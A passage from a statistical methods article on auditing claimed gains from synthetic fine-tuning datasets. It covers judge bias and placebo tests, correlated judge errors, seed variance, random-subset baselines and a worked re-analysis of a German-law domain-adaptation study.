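In the last case, each judge favours its own side's student by 5 points, and both also give Student A 4 points for longer answers. Averaging the two judges cancels the first bias but not the second, so the worse student comes out ahead even though each side has a judge.

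Two judges can also produce different gaps because one gives more random verdicts, which shrink the gap. Gaps of +8 and +4 can therefore arise without any favouritism, but random verdicts could only turn a real 8-point lead into a deficit through sampling error.

The researcher can measure that error by calculating the interaction for each question and averaging the results. If the two judges disagree on a fifth of each student's answers, and the disagreements about the two students are unrelated, the 95% interval extends about 5 points either side of the 10-point interaction. That interaction would therefore be distinguishable from zero, but one of 4 points would not.

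### What a neutral judge adds

A neutral judge gives a third measurement of the gap between the students. If it puts Student A 7 points ahead and has no bias, Judge 1 overstates A's lead by 1 point and Judge 2 understates it by 9, so most of the interaction comes from Judge 2. If the neutral judge puts Student A 12 points ahead, family preference alone can't explain the results, because even the judge from A's side found a smaller lead.

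Using a neutral judge, one unrelated to the teachers, removes one source of bias but leaves others, such as a preference for longer answers. A gap of +3 from a neutral judge would suggest that the two related judges have equal and opposite biases, but it wouldn't prove it. In the last row of the table above, the true gain is −1, yet a neutral judge that gave Student A 4 extra points for length would also produce a gap of +3.

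*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulation. Its first judge was one of the twelve, so the study added a second judge, phi4-mini, from a different model family than any of them. The paper calls phi4-mini a "cross-model" judge and pairs it with human checks, because either judge may be wrong when the two disagree.

The study's plan, set in advance, was also to treat a reversal in one model's ranking as a central finding only if the new judge's verdicts supported it. The reversal held when those verdicts supplemented the original scoring rule, but not when they replaced it. The plan hadn't specified which method would count, so the paper reports both results. Someone auditing a gain should decide beforehand which judge will be decisive and exactly how its verdicts will be used.

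### Placebo tests

A placebo test gives the judge a comparison in which the correct difference is zero. The simplest version shows it two copies of the same answer. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public collection of better and worse answers, and counted how often a judge preferred one copy over the other. The title refers to the small current that flows in a light sensor even in the dark.

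Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B called all 102 pairs a tie, both with neutral instructions and with stricter ones that demanded more evidence for a preference. Zero errors in 102 trials doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/102) = 2.9%

With neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner in two of 102 pairs. The upper bound on its error rate was 6.0%, above the 5% limit that Usami and colleagues had set. Its true error rate may still be below 5%, but 102 pairs are too few to rule out a higher one.

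A preference between identical answers can't reflect a difference in quality. If the judge always picks the copy shown first, it has a position bias, which judging each pair in both orders will cancel. If it picks the first copy on some questions and the second on others, it is probably choosing at random when it should declare a tie.

A judge can also pass this test and be useless, since one that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score. With the strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one of two identical answers. But when one answer was better, it called about a third of the pairs ties and picked the better answer only 58.8% of the time, compared with 82.4% under the neutral instructions.

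Identical answers can't reveal whether a judge prefers a certain length or style, because they don't differ in either. Answers that differ in form but are equally good would be a better test, but equal quality is hard to certify outside programming. Usami and colleagues built 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program, a differently written program that gave the same output on every allowed input, and a faulty one. Three judges called every equivalent pair a tie, whichever program came first. However, the judges had been told to ignore style and length, and the programs were simple, so this is weak evidence about how they would compare two long pieces of advice.

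For a comparison of datasets, the most relevant placebo is a pair of students trained on the same dataset with different seeds. Their true difference should be small, and because they share a teacher, a judge's bias towards that teacher can't favour either student. Suppose Judge 1 puts the first student 3 points ahead and Judge 2 puts it 2.5 points ahead. The interaction is only half a point, so both judges measure nearly the same gap, which comes from chance in training. A real gap of 3 points between Student A and Student B would then be unremarkable, because changing the seed alone can produce one that large.

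If the difference is +3 under Judge 1 and −3 under Judge 2, the interaction is 6 points even though the training data is the same. The two judges must be scoring chance features of the students differently, so an interaction of 10 between the real datasets becomes much weaker evidence of preference leakage. A result near zero is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the judges would score a style that only one of the real datasets teaches.

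A placebo test is also possible without new training. A program randomly swaps the labels A and B on some of the questions, recalculates the interaction, and repeats this thousands of times to show how large an interaction can arise by chance. *Who Judges Matters* used a similar test with 5,000 shuffles and reported a p-value of 0.0002 for its average family bonus.

### When a second judge changes the finding

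Some apparent gains shrink or disappear with a second judge. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) studied image generators that work from a written plan. They replaced the plan with one sentence from another model, Qwen3-8B, and had a judge score the images from 0 to 2. On two systems, the images made from the sentence scored 0.13 and 0.11 points higher than those made from the system's own plan. When another judge scored the same images, the margins fell to 0.00 and 0.05.

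The second judge scored the images from the original plans almost the same as the first had, but scored the images from the new sentence about 0.15 points lower. That was enough to remove the finding, so Xu and colleagues claim only that the sentence works as well as the plan. Both original margins were already fragile, at only about two standard errors from zero. The paper describes the second judge as coming from a different family, but both judges are Qwen models, as is the model that wrote the sentence.

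A much larger gap, in a study of image editing, remained when the judge changed. Gui's *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested whether models notice what else has to change when someone edits the text in a picture. For example, if a poster's discount drops from 50% to 30%, the price should change too. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, four models scored 47.5 points higher at finding these consequences when the prompt listed them than when it didn't. One of the four was also a Claude model, so Gui had DeepSeek-V4-flash, which is unrelated to the four, grade the same responses. The gap was then 47.2 points, and it was also large with GPT-4o as judge.

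This is good evidence that the Claude judge didn't create the gap, but it's an easier case than a comparison of datasets. The same four models appear on both sides, so a judge's preference for one of them would mostly cancel out. The judges also had an annotated list of correct answers. Even so, DeepSeek was noticeably stricter than Claude on one secondary condition, where the prompt gave only a general checklist, so the main result held up better than some of the details.

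More often, changing the judge alters the size of a gain but not its direction. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop medical models from giving unsafe, overconfident answers. The prompt reduced such answers by 24.7 points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 1,200 pairs. GPT-5.4-nano was much stricter overall, by margins that ranged from about 5 points for Grok 4.3 to 54 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A judge this uneven could easily distort a comparison between those two models.

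Scores on concrete criteria seem to change less when the judge changes. In *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), one Gemini model wrote practice tasks for AI agents and another graded them. On whether the tasks used software tools correctly, a Qwen judge's average score was within about a point of the Gemini judge's on a 100-point scale. On whether the conversations were coherent, the Qwen judge's average was 16 points lower, and the two judges disagreed about which set of tasks was worst.

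Changing the judge can also move a gap in the opposite direction from the one expected if judges prefer models from their own family. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), answers from Claude Code led those of an agent that used a GPT model by 18.2 points under a GPT judge and by 12.2 under a Claude judge. If each judge had favoured its own family, the lead would have been larger under the Claude judge, so something else must have caused most of the change.

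A judge's preference for models from its own family doesn't always change who wins. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges scored models at a questioning game about research ideas, and each scored its own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges' scores would predict. Yet the Qwen judge, used alone, ranked the Qwen player last, and GPT-5.4 came first under every judge. A judge can therefore rank its own family's model last and still favor it, by placing it less far behind than it deserves.

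### Judges that share their mistakes

Agreement between judges is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently, and the image-planning study gives reason to doubt that they do. Both Qwen judges scored pictures made from a short correct description about 0.23 points above pictures made from the generator's own reasoning. On 40 further prompts, two people put the difference at 0.03, while the first judge put it at 0.38. The human sample was too small to rule out a true difference of about 0.2, but the second judge's agreement was clearly weaker evidence than it seemed.

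Judges from different developers also share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and compared them with the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, although independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

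effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but unanimous verdicts would almost always have been right if the votes had been independent.

Newer and more accurate judges still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. In a separate panel of ten smaller judges, up to 28% of comparisons looked significant when every vote counted as a separate observation but not when each question counted once. A researcher with three judges and 500 questions therefore has 500 observations, not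 1,500.

It isn't clear how much choosing a judge from another developer helps. For the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini judges and 0.42 between judges from different developers. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. When Yang and colleagues had the smallest Qwen3 model vote five times on a set of difficult comparisons, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

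Shared mistakes do no harm to a comparison if they affect both students equally. Unfortunately, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. They measured similarity as agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they are both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by using the probabilities the models gave to each option, so that two different wrong answers don't count as agreement.

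Nine judges then marked free-form answers from other models right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured accuracy separately by asking the same questions in multiple-choice form. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its family, as right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This pattern also appeared with models from outside the judge's family.

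The result is a correlation, and multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control. Still, the result suggests that a judge unrelated to Teacher B can share Student B's misconceptions and mark them correct. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they improve, so this problem may be growing.

In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, the information-retrieval researcher Laura Dietz argues more generally that a judge loses its value once developers build its preferences into the systems it grades. Panels, hidden labels and judges from other families don't prevent this, because developers can optimise against those too. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), by Dietz and colleagues, demonstrates the circularity with search systems that use a model judge to help rank documents. One system scored 0.81 when a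 model judge graded it and 0.63 when people did.

Dietz accepts that using a judge inside a system can produce real improvements that people confirm, but she rejects using the same kind of judge to measure them. Her argument applies to datasets whose makers used a judge to filter examples or choose between versions, even if that judge wrote none of the answers. It is weaker for a single comparison scored by a judge that nobody used to build either dataset.

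### Combining the audits with a reference measure

A reference measure that needs no judge helps because its errors have different sources. Three judges may all overrate long answers or mark the same false statement as correct, but a program's tests or a carefully written answer key won't share those errors. For open-ended work, new human labels on the students' own answers are the most useful reference, because they cover the same qualities as the judge and can be used to correct the size of the gap.

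The table below gives the most likely explanations for combinations of results from the three judges, style-matched regrading and a reference measure. "None" means a gap within the margin of error, and "own student" means each related judge favours its own relative's student. A weak test can produce "none" in any column.

| Related judges favour | Neutral judge favours | After regrading in one style | Reference measure favours | Likely explanation |
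|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | Real gain for A, though its size may be wrong |
| Own student | None | None | None | Preference leakage without a measurable gain |
| Own student | A | A | A | Real gain for A, with preference leakage on top |
| A (only A's relative) | None | None | None | Bias in the judge related to Teacher A |
| A | A | None | None | A style that all the judges like, or useful detail that the rewriting removed |
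| A | A | A | None | A gain that the reference doesn't cover, or a mistake that the judges share |
| A | A | A | B | Different abilities improved, a test format that suits B, or a shared mistake |
| None | None | None | A | A gain that the judges can't recognise, or a test format that suits A |

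## Repeated training runs and fair baselines

A comparison can show a false gain even when the judge is unbiased. The test questions are a sample, and the other student might score higher on a different 500. Each student comes from one training run, and a second run on the same dataset would produce a somewhat different model. Researchers who try several versions also tend to publish the one with the best score, which is often partly due to luck. Correcting the judge's errors with labelled answers doesn't fix any of these problems.

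### Variation between questions

Suppose a test has 500 questions with an answer key, and Student A gets 60% right and Student B 56%. The standard error (SE) of a score is the amount by which it would typically vary if the researcher drew other questions of the same kind. For a share p of n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.2 points for each student here. If the students had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap would be

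SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = 3.1 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so the 4-point gap has a margin of 6.1 points.

But the students answered the same questions and, as with the labelled answers earlier, this usually narrows the interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the two scores on each question:

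paired SE = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two students' scores across the questions. If Student A alone is right on 70 questions and Student B alone is right on 50, r is 0.51 and the standard error falls to 2.2 points. The margin of error is 4.3 points, so the interval still just includes zero. Pairing reduces the standard error here as much as doubling the number of questions would, without adding any.

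A pairwise win rate is already paired, because the judge is given both answers to the same question. The 59% win rate in the running example has a margin of error of about 4 points.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are often related. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) uses HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, as an example. If two typical models each solve about half the questions, their scores must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing their results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

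### Variation between training runs

A win rate clearly above 50% is good evidence that Student A writes better answers than Student B. It is weaker evidence about the datasets, because each dataset has produced only one student. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any weights that fine-tuning adds, and both can affect the result. With k training runs per dataset,

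variance of the gap = V / n + 2s² / k

where V is the variance of the difference across questions, n is the number of questions, and s is the standard deviation of true performance between seeds. More questions shrink only the first term. If s is 2 points and V is the same as in the example above, the standard errors are:

| Runs per dataset | Questions | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
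| 1 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | unlimited | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 500 | 2.7 points |
| 3 | 5,000 | 1.8 points |

Adding two runs per dataset helps more than adding 4,500 questions. A single run per dataset, as in the German law study in the next section, gives no estimate of s.

Measurements of s vary widely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had written down.

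The low score may be partly due to format, since that model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Three runs are also too few to estimate s precisely. The estimate was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

Other studies found much less variation, at least on some tasks. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.8 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, over three runs on each of two Qwen3 models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained an older model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.07 points on one task and 18 on another.

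Small or noisy datasets seem to make training less stable. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.59 points between two runs on a fifth of its data, while four runs on all the data differed by only 0.1 points. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that when Llama 2 was trained on data with 40% of the labels flipped, one seed did no worse than usual, one lost 11%, and one collapsed. Researchers therefore can't safely borrow s from another study and have to measure it with their own model, data and test.

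A synthetic dataset is also only one sample of what the teacher could write, because the teacher would give different answers if asked again. Repeating only the fine-tuning shows whether one particular dataset is better than another. To find out whether one teacher writes better training data than another, the researcher has to regenerate the data as well. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) ran both generation and fine-tuning four times for three models learning to use unfamiliar programming libraries, and found standard deviations of 0.33 to 1.49 points. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares data sources at a fixed budget, ran every configuration twice with new generation and selection seeds. The win rates changed modestly, but the ranking of the sources stayed the same.

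### An example with three seeds

Suppose a researcher trains three students on each dataset and tests all six on the same 500 questions:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 63% | 58% | 62% | 61% | 2.6 |
| Dataset B | 59% | 56% | 59% | 58% | 1.7 |

Dataset A leads by 3 points on average. With one run per dataset, the researcher could have found anything from a 1-point lead for B to a 7-point lead for A. The standard error across runs is

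√(2.6² / 3 + 1.7² / 3) = 1.8 points

With so few runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the lead instead of 1.96. It runs from −2.1 to 8.1 points, which includes zero, so the lead could easily be chance.

That interval accounts for random variation between training runs but not for the choice of questions, which is the same for all six students. To account for the questions too, the researcher averages each question's scores over the three runs and calculates the paired standard error across questions. If that is also 1.8 points, the combined standard error is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. This is slightly too large because random variation in individual answers is counted in both parts. Treating each dataset's 1,500 answers as independent would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the 3-point lead would wrongly look significant.

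Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs that would provide a 90% chance of detecting a gain:

runs per dataset ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × s / gain]²

If the standard deviation across runs (s) is 2.2 points, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 12 runs per dataset. The paper's largest effect was 6.3 points, but its s was twice as large, so detecting that effect would have taken about 11 runs per dataset, which exceeded the researchers' budget.

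When each dataset has only one run, estimating s from repeated runs of one configuration can still show which gaps are too small to trust. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a study of tools for interpreting models, derives a threshold of 3.93 × s when s comes from five runs. If s is 2 points, a gap would have to be nearly 8 points to reach that threshold.

### Random subsets as a baseline

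Many comparisons test a method for selecting a small training set from a large pool. Better results than training on the full pool don't show that the method selects well, because a smaller set might do better however it was chosen. The fair baseline is a random subset of the same size from the same pool, preferably several of them.

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested four selection methods this way in more than 60 configurations, with LLaMA-7B as the base model, four source datasets and three random draws. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, only DEITA, which looks for high-scoring examples that differ from those already chosen, consistently beat the random subsets. Another method was the best of the four when choosing 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset and the worst when choosing 10,000.

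The choice of test mattered as much. Random subsets came last on MMLU alone but were competitive on an average of seven tests. The AlpacaEval comparisons used only 300 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so some of the reversals may be noise. The methods did find something useful, since random subsets that excluded every example any method chose usually did worse than the rest.

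Later work supports the narrower conclusion that general measures of quality rarely beat random selection, but selection for a known task can. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, drew five random sets of 10,000 examples from a pool of a million. Qwen2-7B models trained on these sets averaged between 57.0% and 59.3%. Of six selection methods, three scored below that range, two within it, and one 0.3 points above it. None was significantly better than random, but the test pooled scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty, so it could have missed a gain of a few points.

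Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found a method that clearly beat random selection. It picks examples that the base model represents internally in much the same way as a few samples of the target task. Models trained on the 10,000 examples it chose for each task, from a pool of 5.8 million, averaged 50.5 over seven tests, compared with 41.1 for models trained on random sets balanced across sources. They ran each selection method only once and averaged three runs for the random sets, but a lead of 9.4 points is unlikely to be luck.

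In the same experiment, the difficulty measure from the Alpaca selection study averaged only 35.8. It scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, which uses a model as judge, compared with 29.0 for balanced random selection, but on MMLU it scored lower, 41.9 compared with 45.3. A researcher who used only AlpacaEval would have reported a large gain.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) used three seeds for each method and three random draws. Targeted selection usually helped with small budgets such as 500 examples, but random subsets often matched or beat popular methods as the budget grew towards 10,000. The results also changed with the pool. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports gains over random selection with about 8,000 examples, but it measures how well the student predicts test answers. Nayak and colleagues found that better prediction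 doesn't always lead to better task scores.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran a similar control. They had predicted that 15,607 examples selected for the structure of their reasoning would beat the same number chosen at random by more than 2 points. The selected set scored 69.5% and the random set 69.0%. They conclude that selection does nothing. But with s at 4.4 points and one run for each set, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the experiment couldn't have detected the gain they predicted.

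### What has to be equal

A random baseline is fair only if both sides get the same resources, and the number of examples is only the first of them.

Datasets with the same number of examples can contain different amounts of text. If Teacher A's answers average 400 tokens and Teacher B's 100, Student A trains on four times as much answer text from the same 10,000 questions. Matching tokens instead gives Student B more questions. Both can be matched only if the answers have the same average length, so running the comparison each way shows whether the gain depends on which one is matched. *DataEvolver* (2026), a system for preparing training data, normally matches examples. In a check with 1.5 million tokens on each side, training on its data still gave a score of 92.2% on the harder ARC questions, compared with 89.0% for the raw data, so extra text can't explain that lead.

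One teacher can look better than another because the two answered different prompts. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes two prompts built from the same restaurant reviews, one asking for a full review and the other asking only whether a review is positive. Examples of the first kind teach a student to write at length, and examples of the second kind teach it to answer in one word, whichever teacher wrote the answers. A comparison of two teachers should therefore give both the same prompts.

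If someone discards Teacher A's wrong answers but keeps Teacher B's, the resulting gain comes from the filtering. Filtering both sets by the same rule helps, but each may then lose different questions, and the weaker teacher's set will probably lose more of the hard ones. Keeping only the questions on which both teachers' answers pass avoids this, though it may leave an easier set.

Filtering a dataset can also cost more than training on all of it. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that the difficulty-based method cost $111 to run on Alpaca, while fine-tuning on the whole dataset cost about $16. A selected subset that does slightly better may still not justify the expense, because the money could have been spent on something else.

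Tuning effort is harder to equalise. A researcher who tries ten learning rates for the favoured dataset and one for its rival may find a gain that comes from the search rather than the data. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) shows the same problem in comparisons of training methods. Several variants of LoRA, a way to fine-tune with less memory and compute, reached similar peak scores once each had a well-chosen learning rate.

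Giving both datasets the same learning rate can be unfair too, because that rate may suit one better than the other. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on two versions of a pre-training dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly increasing the learning rate changed which version did better. They argue for judging each dataset at its own best settings. In a fine-tuning comparison, the researcher can do this by giving both datasets the same list of settings and the same number of trials, then picking the best setting for each using questions that are not in the final test.

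### Chance winners

Reporting only the best of several runs produces a false gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the best run alone "identifies the luckiest draw". If s is 2 points, the best of five runs will score on average 2.3 points above the dataset's true level. Comparing that run with a single run on an equally good dataset will usually show a gain.

The same thing happens when a researcher tries many datasets. If ten datasets are equally good and each gets one training run, the winner will score about 3 points above the average from seed variation alone. Retraining the winner and a rival with new seeds, and testing them on new questions, removes this advantage.

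Using several judges and benchmarks further raises the chance of a false positive. Three judges and four benchmarks give twelve comparisons. If the datasets are equally good and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The actual chance is lower because the judges grade the same answers, but it is still well above 5%.

Holm's method corrects for this. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first result is significant. *evalci* (2026), a Python package, applies such corrections to every comparison between models, including those a researcher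 might not have reported.

Choosing one main measure in advance is simpler. For example, the researcher might choose the neutral judge's win rate on 500 specified questions, with ties counted as half and five runs per dataset, and claim a gain only if the 95% interval lies entirely above 50%. The researcher then can't switch to a judge that gives a better result, drop ties to widen the lead, exclude a bad run, or keep adding seeds until the result becomes significant. The paper can still report other measures as exploratory results.

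The plan should also set limits within which a difference would not count as meaningful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits before testing whether a model has changed. If the limits were 2 points either way, the three-seed example, with its interval from −2.1 to 8.1, would establish neither a gain nor the absence of a meaningful difference.

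## A worked audit of two synthetic datasets for German law

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned two open models on each of two synthetic datasets about German law. They graded the resulting models with both a model as judge and multiple-choice tests, so we can apply the checks from the earlier sections to a real comparison. For one dataset, the gains were very large under the judge but much smaller on the multiple-choice tests. For the other, only one of the two measures showed a gain.

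### The design and the results

Both datasets consist of questions and answers that a language model wrote from the text of German statutes. GPT-4 wrote the simple dataset from a single prompt, and a typical question asks which provision governs a given matter. The graded dataset has four levels of difficulty. Questions at the first level ask what a section of a statute means, those at the second put the question in a client's words, those at the third apply the section to a realistic dispute, and those at the fourth combine several sections.

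The base models were the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and every run used the same training settings. Two of the four tests draw on the German Civil Code (BGB), and the other two on LegalMC4, a collection of legal documents from the web. In the LegalMC4 tests, the model must find its answer in a passage that may contain a lot of irrelevant text. Each source has one test with open questions, which GPT-4.1 marked for factual correctness, and one multiple-choice test, which Bashir and colleagues added to avoid grading bias. They excluded the passages used in the tests from the training data.

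| Model | Training data | Civil code, judged (715 questions) | Civil code, multiple choice (1,845) | Web documents, judged (732) | Web documents, multiple choice (1,315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | None | 39.2% | 64.0% | 43.0% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Simple | 37.6% | 64.2% | 35.4% | 59.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Graded | 59.2% | 68.2% | 55.4% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 36.8% | 67.0% | 38.7% | 66.8% |
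| Gemma 3 12B | Simple | 46.6% | 67.1% | 41.8% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Graded | 76.4% | 75.1% | 54.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 62.7% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | None | 74.7% | 78.8% | 77.2% | 72.0% |

On the civil code, training on the simple dataset raises Gemma's judged score by 9.8 points but its multiple-choice score by only 0.1. The graded dataset raises the judged score by 39.6 points and the multiple-choice score by 8.1. LLaMA loses 7.6 judged points on web documents after training on the simple dataset, while its multiple-choice scores hardly change.

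### Who wrote what, and what the judge saw

The judge, GPT-4.1, is a later model from the same family as GPT-4, the simple dataset's teacher. Its relationship to the graded dataset is less clear, because the appendix gives the prompts for all four levels but not the model that answered them. The appendix does identify GPT-4 as the filter that removed about a quarter of the graded pairs, and GPT-4 may well have written the answers too. If it did, any preference the judge has for models trained on GPT-4's answers would partly cancel when the two datasets are compared, but would still inflate both models' gains over the base model.

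The appendix doesn't identify who wrote the test questions either. It also doesn't include the judging prompt, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference, read the statute, or relied on its own knowledge of German law. The one test question printed in the paper comes with an answer, so reference answers probably existed.

Bashir and colleagues support their choice of judge by citing high correlations with human experts in similar work. Their source is *Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance* (Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study of a chatbot that answers compliance questions for staff at PricewaterhouseCoopers. The judge in that study was GPT-4o, not GPT-4.1, and its prompt included an expected answer written by an expert. Its scores for 124 answers correlated at 0.70 with the experts' scores. That correlation is respectable, but it can't show whether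 a different judge would make equal errors when scoring two differently trained students.

Evidence on German law is slightly less reassuring for answers written by models. In *BenGER*, the judge's grades correlated with the blind human graders' average at 0.76 across 45 case solutions, but at 0.64 on those written by models.

### What the test sizes rule out

For Gemma and the simple dataset, the unpaired 95% margin on the judged gain of 9.8 points is

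1.96 × √[(0.368 × 0.632 + 0.466 × 0.534) / 715] = 5.1 points

and the margin on the multiple-choice gain of 0.1 points is

1.96 × √[(0.670 × 0.330 + 0.671 × 0.329) / 1,845] = 3.0 points

The judged gain therefore lies between about 5 and 15 points, and the multiple-choice gain between about −3 and 3. A lucky choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole judged gain, and multiple-choice accuracy probably didn't rise by as much as 5 points. A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals, but it needs the results for each question. Neither kind of interval accounts for bias in the judge or chance variation between training runs.

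LLaMA's loss of 7.6 judged points on web documents has a margin of 5.0, so it too is probably more than sampling error. The loss counts against the idea that GPT-4.1 gives a large bonus to anything trained on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4.1 could still be giving a small bonus if LLaMA's answers got worse by more than the drop in score.

### Why a 12-billion-parameter student beat GPT-5-mini

The best student, Gemma trained on the graded dataset, beats GPT-5-mini by 13.7 points on the judged civil-code questions but trails it by 0.7 points on the multiple-choice ones. The margins of error are 4.7 and 2.8 points, so the choice of questions doesn't easily explain the judged lead. Bashir and colleagues also report that the student beats GPT-5, but only by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of 4.5. They ran both GPT-5 models with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered those models' scores.

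#### A multiple-choice test that separates models less

GPT-5 leads GPT-5-mini by 12.0 points on the judged civil-code test and by only 3.0 on the multiple-choice one. Four models in the table had no training on either dataset, and their civil-code scores give a rough exchange rate between the two tests. The best-fitting straight line is

judged score = 53.4 + 2.54 × (multiple-choice score − 71.4)

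On this line, one multiple-choice point corresponds to about two and a half judged points, so a true multiple-choice gain of 3 points, which the margin of error allows, would correspond to nearly 8 judged points. The simple dataset's strange pair of results for Gemma could therefore come mostly from a small real gain that the multiple-choice test was too insensitive to detect.

The same ratio of judged points to multiple-choice points doesn't explain the graded dataset's results. Gemma's multiple-choice gain of 8.1 points corresponds to about 21 judged points, but its judged gain was 39.6. Both graded students score about 14 points above the line fitted to the four untrained models, while none of those four is more than 5.4 points away from it. Four models are very few for fitting a line, but some other explanation seems necessary.

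#### Favour from a related judge

Family preference is a weak explanation for the lead over GPT-5-mini, because GPT-5-mini belongs to the judge's family too. The result also reverses on web documents, where the student trails GPT-5-mini by 15.6 judged points although their multiple-choice scores are almost equal. If the judge generally favored the student's style, the student should have benefited on both tests.

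We can calculate how lenient the judge would have to be to produce the reported gains if fine-tuning had taught Gemma nothing. Suppose the judge passes 90% of base Gemma's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so that the score of 36.8% corresponds to a true accuracy of 33.5%. To report 46.6% for the student trained on the simple dataset, the judge would have to pass 25% of that student's wrong answers, which is easy to imagine. To report 76.4% for the student trained on the graded dataset, it would have to pass 70%, which would be extraordinarily lenient.

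#### Habits that match the marking

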